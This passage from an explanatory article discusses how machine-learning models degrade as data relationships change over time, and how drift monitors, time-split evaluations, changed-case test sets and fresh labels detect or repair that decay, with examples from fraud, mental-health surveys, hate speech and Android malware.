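Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor because they are available as soon as someone uses the model. Outcomes take longer, and in fraud detection they arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). But monitoring inputs reveals only covariate shift. From its inputs alone, the café that predicts orders from the weather would notice a hot summer but not the new fashion for iced coffee. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states formally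 that, without outcomes, a monitor can't detect a change in P(Y|X) unless P(X) changes too.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, demonstrated this with a model that predicts whether technology workers seek treatment for their mental health. The model relied heavily on one survey question about whether a condition interfered with work. The researchers built a simulation from the survey data and gradually weakened the link between that answer and treatment, without changing how common each answer was. The model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

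None of the three types of input monitor gave a reliable alarm. One raised alarms at 14 of the 21 stages, but some came before the model had become any worse, and the researchers attribute them to chance variation across 22 inputs. A monitor that used outcomes raised its first alarm after about ten days when the outcomes arrived immediately, but raised none before the simulation ended when they arrived a month late. The delay presumably only postponed the alarm, which would have come if the simulation had run about a week longer.

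Such monitors are hard to evaluate on real data because usually nobody knows when the relation changed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) therefore inserts artificial changes at known times into seven real datasets. This lets researchers count missed changes and false alarms, but the artificial changes may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

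### Benchmarks that age

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare models. It describes the world at the time it was written, so a model can do well on it by giving answers that were right then. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem for hate speech, where words can change quickly. "Gammon", for example, means ham but has also become a British political insult.

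Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and scored each year separately. Most models became worse at identifying hateful posts and better at identifying harmless ones. For GPT-4o, F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. The researchers suggest that the models rely too much on older meanings, which have more examples in the training data, but did not test this explanation.

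A change in the mix of posts could explain most of the decline. One small model found no hateful posts in any year, and its scores on harmless posts imply that hateful ones fell from about half of the sample in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. F1 for a label drops when the label becomes rarer, even if the model is as good as before. If GPT-4o had recognised the same share of hateful posts and the same share of harmless ones in both years, its F1 on hateful posts would still have fallen to about 0.64. TESSERACT's third rule guards against this distortion.

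In a second experiment, the researchers tested new words directly by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent word of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". The correct label should stay the same, but six of the 20 models changed their answer more than 10% of the time. GPT-4o changed its answer in 9.4% of cases.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues then compared the models' rankings on these two experiments with their rankings on four fixed benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. The eight correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, so a high rank on a fixed benchmark did not predict a high rank on the changing data. But with only 20 models, these estimates are imprecise, and all eight 90% intervals include zero. The fixed benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.36 with one another, and the interval for a single correlation of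 that size would also just include zero. The study is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things, but weak evidence that models with high benchmark scores cope worse with change.

### Tests that detect the error

The most direct improvement on a single time split is to repeat it. Chow and colleagues recommend a rolling window, which means training on one year, testing on the next, then moving both forward. On Transcendent, they report a mean AUT of 0.72 for DREBIN, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and 0.56 for MalScan, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so MalScan's good result in 2018 no longer decides the ranking. The developer has to train the model once for each split, and five years of data provide only four yearly splits. Rolling splits also can't detect a change that happened after the last test year.

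Reporting results by period takes almost no extra work if the records have reliable dates. It would have exposed the error in the opening example, where the model scored 90% on old cases and 10% on recent ones. Short periods make the scores noisy, though. Transcendent has only 75 samples for December 2016, and leaving out that month raised HCC's average AUT from 0.46 to 0.49. A change in the mix of cases can also look like a change in the model's accuracy, as it probably did for hate speech.

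A test set built only from changed cases, such as the 512 Cochrane questions with changed verdicts, avoids dilution by unchanged cases. Someone has to find the changes and confirm both the old and the new answers. This is easier for software libraries than for medicine, because each version of a library documents its functions. The method misses any change that nobody has recorded. A model that always prefers the newer-sounding answer can also score too well, so the test needs some unchanged cases, scored separately.

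Lafrance and colleagues propose simulating changes before they happen. In their main test, the model's precision fell below an acceptable level once the link to the survey question had weakened by about 35%, although this point ranged from 21% to 44% across repeated runs. Precision stayed acceptable when they weakened the links for the next four most important inputs. The simulation needs no new outcomes and shows which link to watch, but someone has to guess which links might change, and the simulation has to resemble the real process.

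When no one knows what has changed, the best test is a random sample of recent cases with fresh labels. In the opening example, 20 cases would be enough. A model that was really 82% accurate would get about 16 right, while the outdated model would get about two. Rare outcomes need a much larger sample. A random sample of 100 Android apps contains only about ten malicious ones, so if a detector missed half of all malware, the estimate of the share it misses could easily be off by 30 percentage points. Reducing that error to ten points takes about 1,000 apps. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand, so labeling that many apps would take two and a half working weeks.

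Fresh labels can also repair a model. Kan and colleagues labelled a share of the new apps every month and added them to the training data. The table shows the AUT over 48 months.

| Share labelled each month | Labels in total | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

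The first 1%, about 42 labels a month, brought almost half of the possible gain for DREBIN. Over longer periods, labels slow the decay but don't stop it. Kamol and colleagues tested two updating methods, each with 400 new labels a month. The better one had an F1 of 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on apps from 2016–2017 and 0.71 on apps from 2018–2025. The other ended at 0.21.

The best labels for repairing a model are not the best for testing it. For the partial updates, Kan and colleagues chose the apps that the detector was least certain about. But a detector can apply an outdated rule very confidently, so this method would rarely select the cases it gets wrong. A developer who wants to know the current error rate therefore needs a separate random sample. Even that is impossible when some outcomes are never observed, as with job applicants whom an employer rejects.
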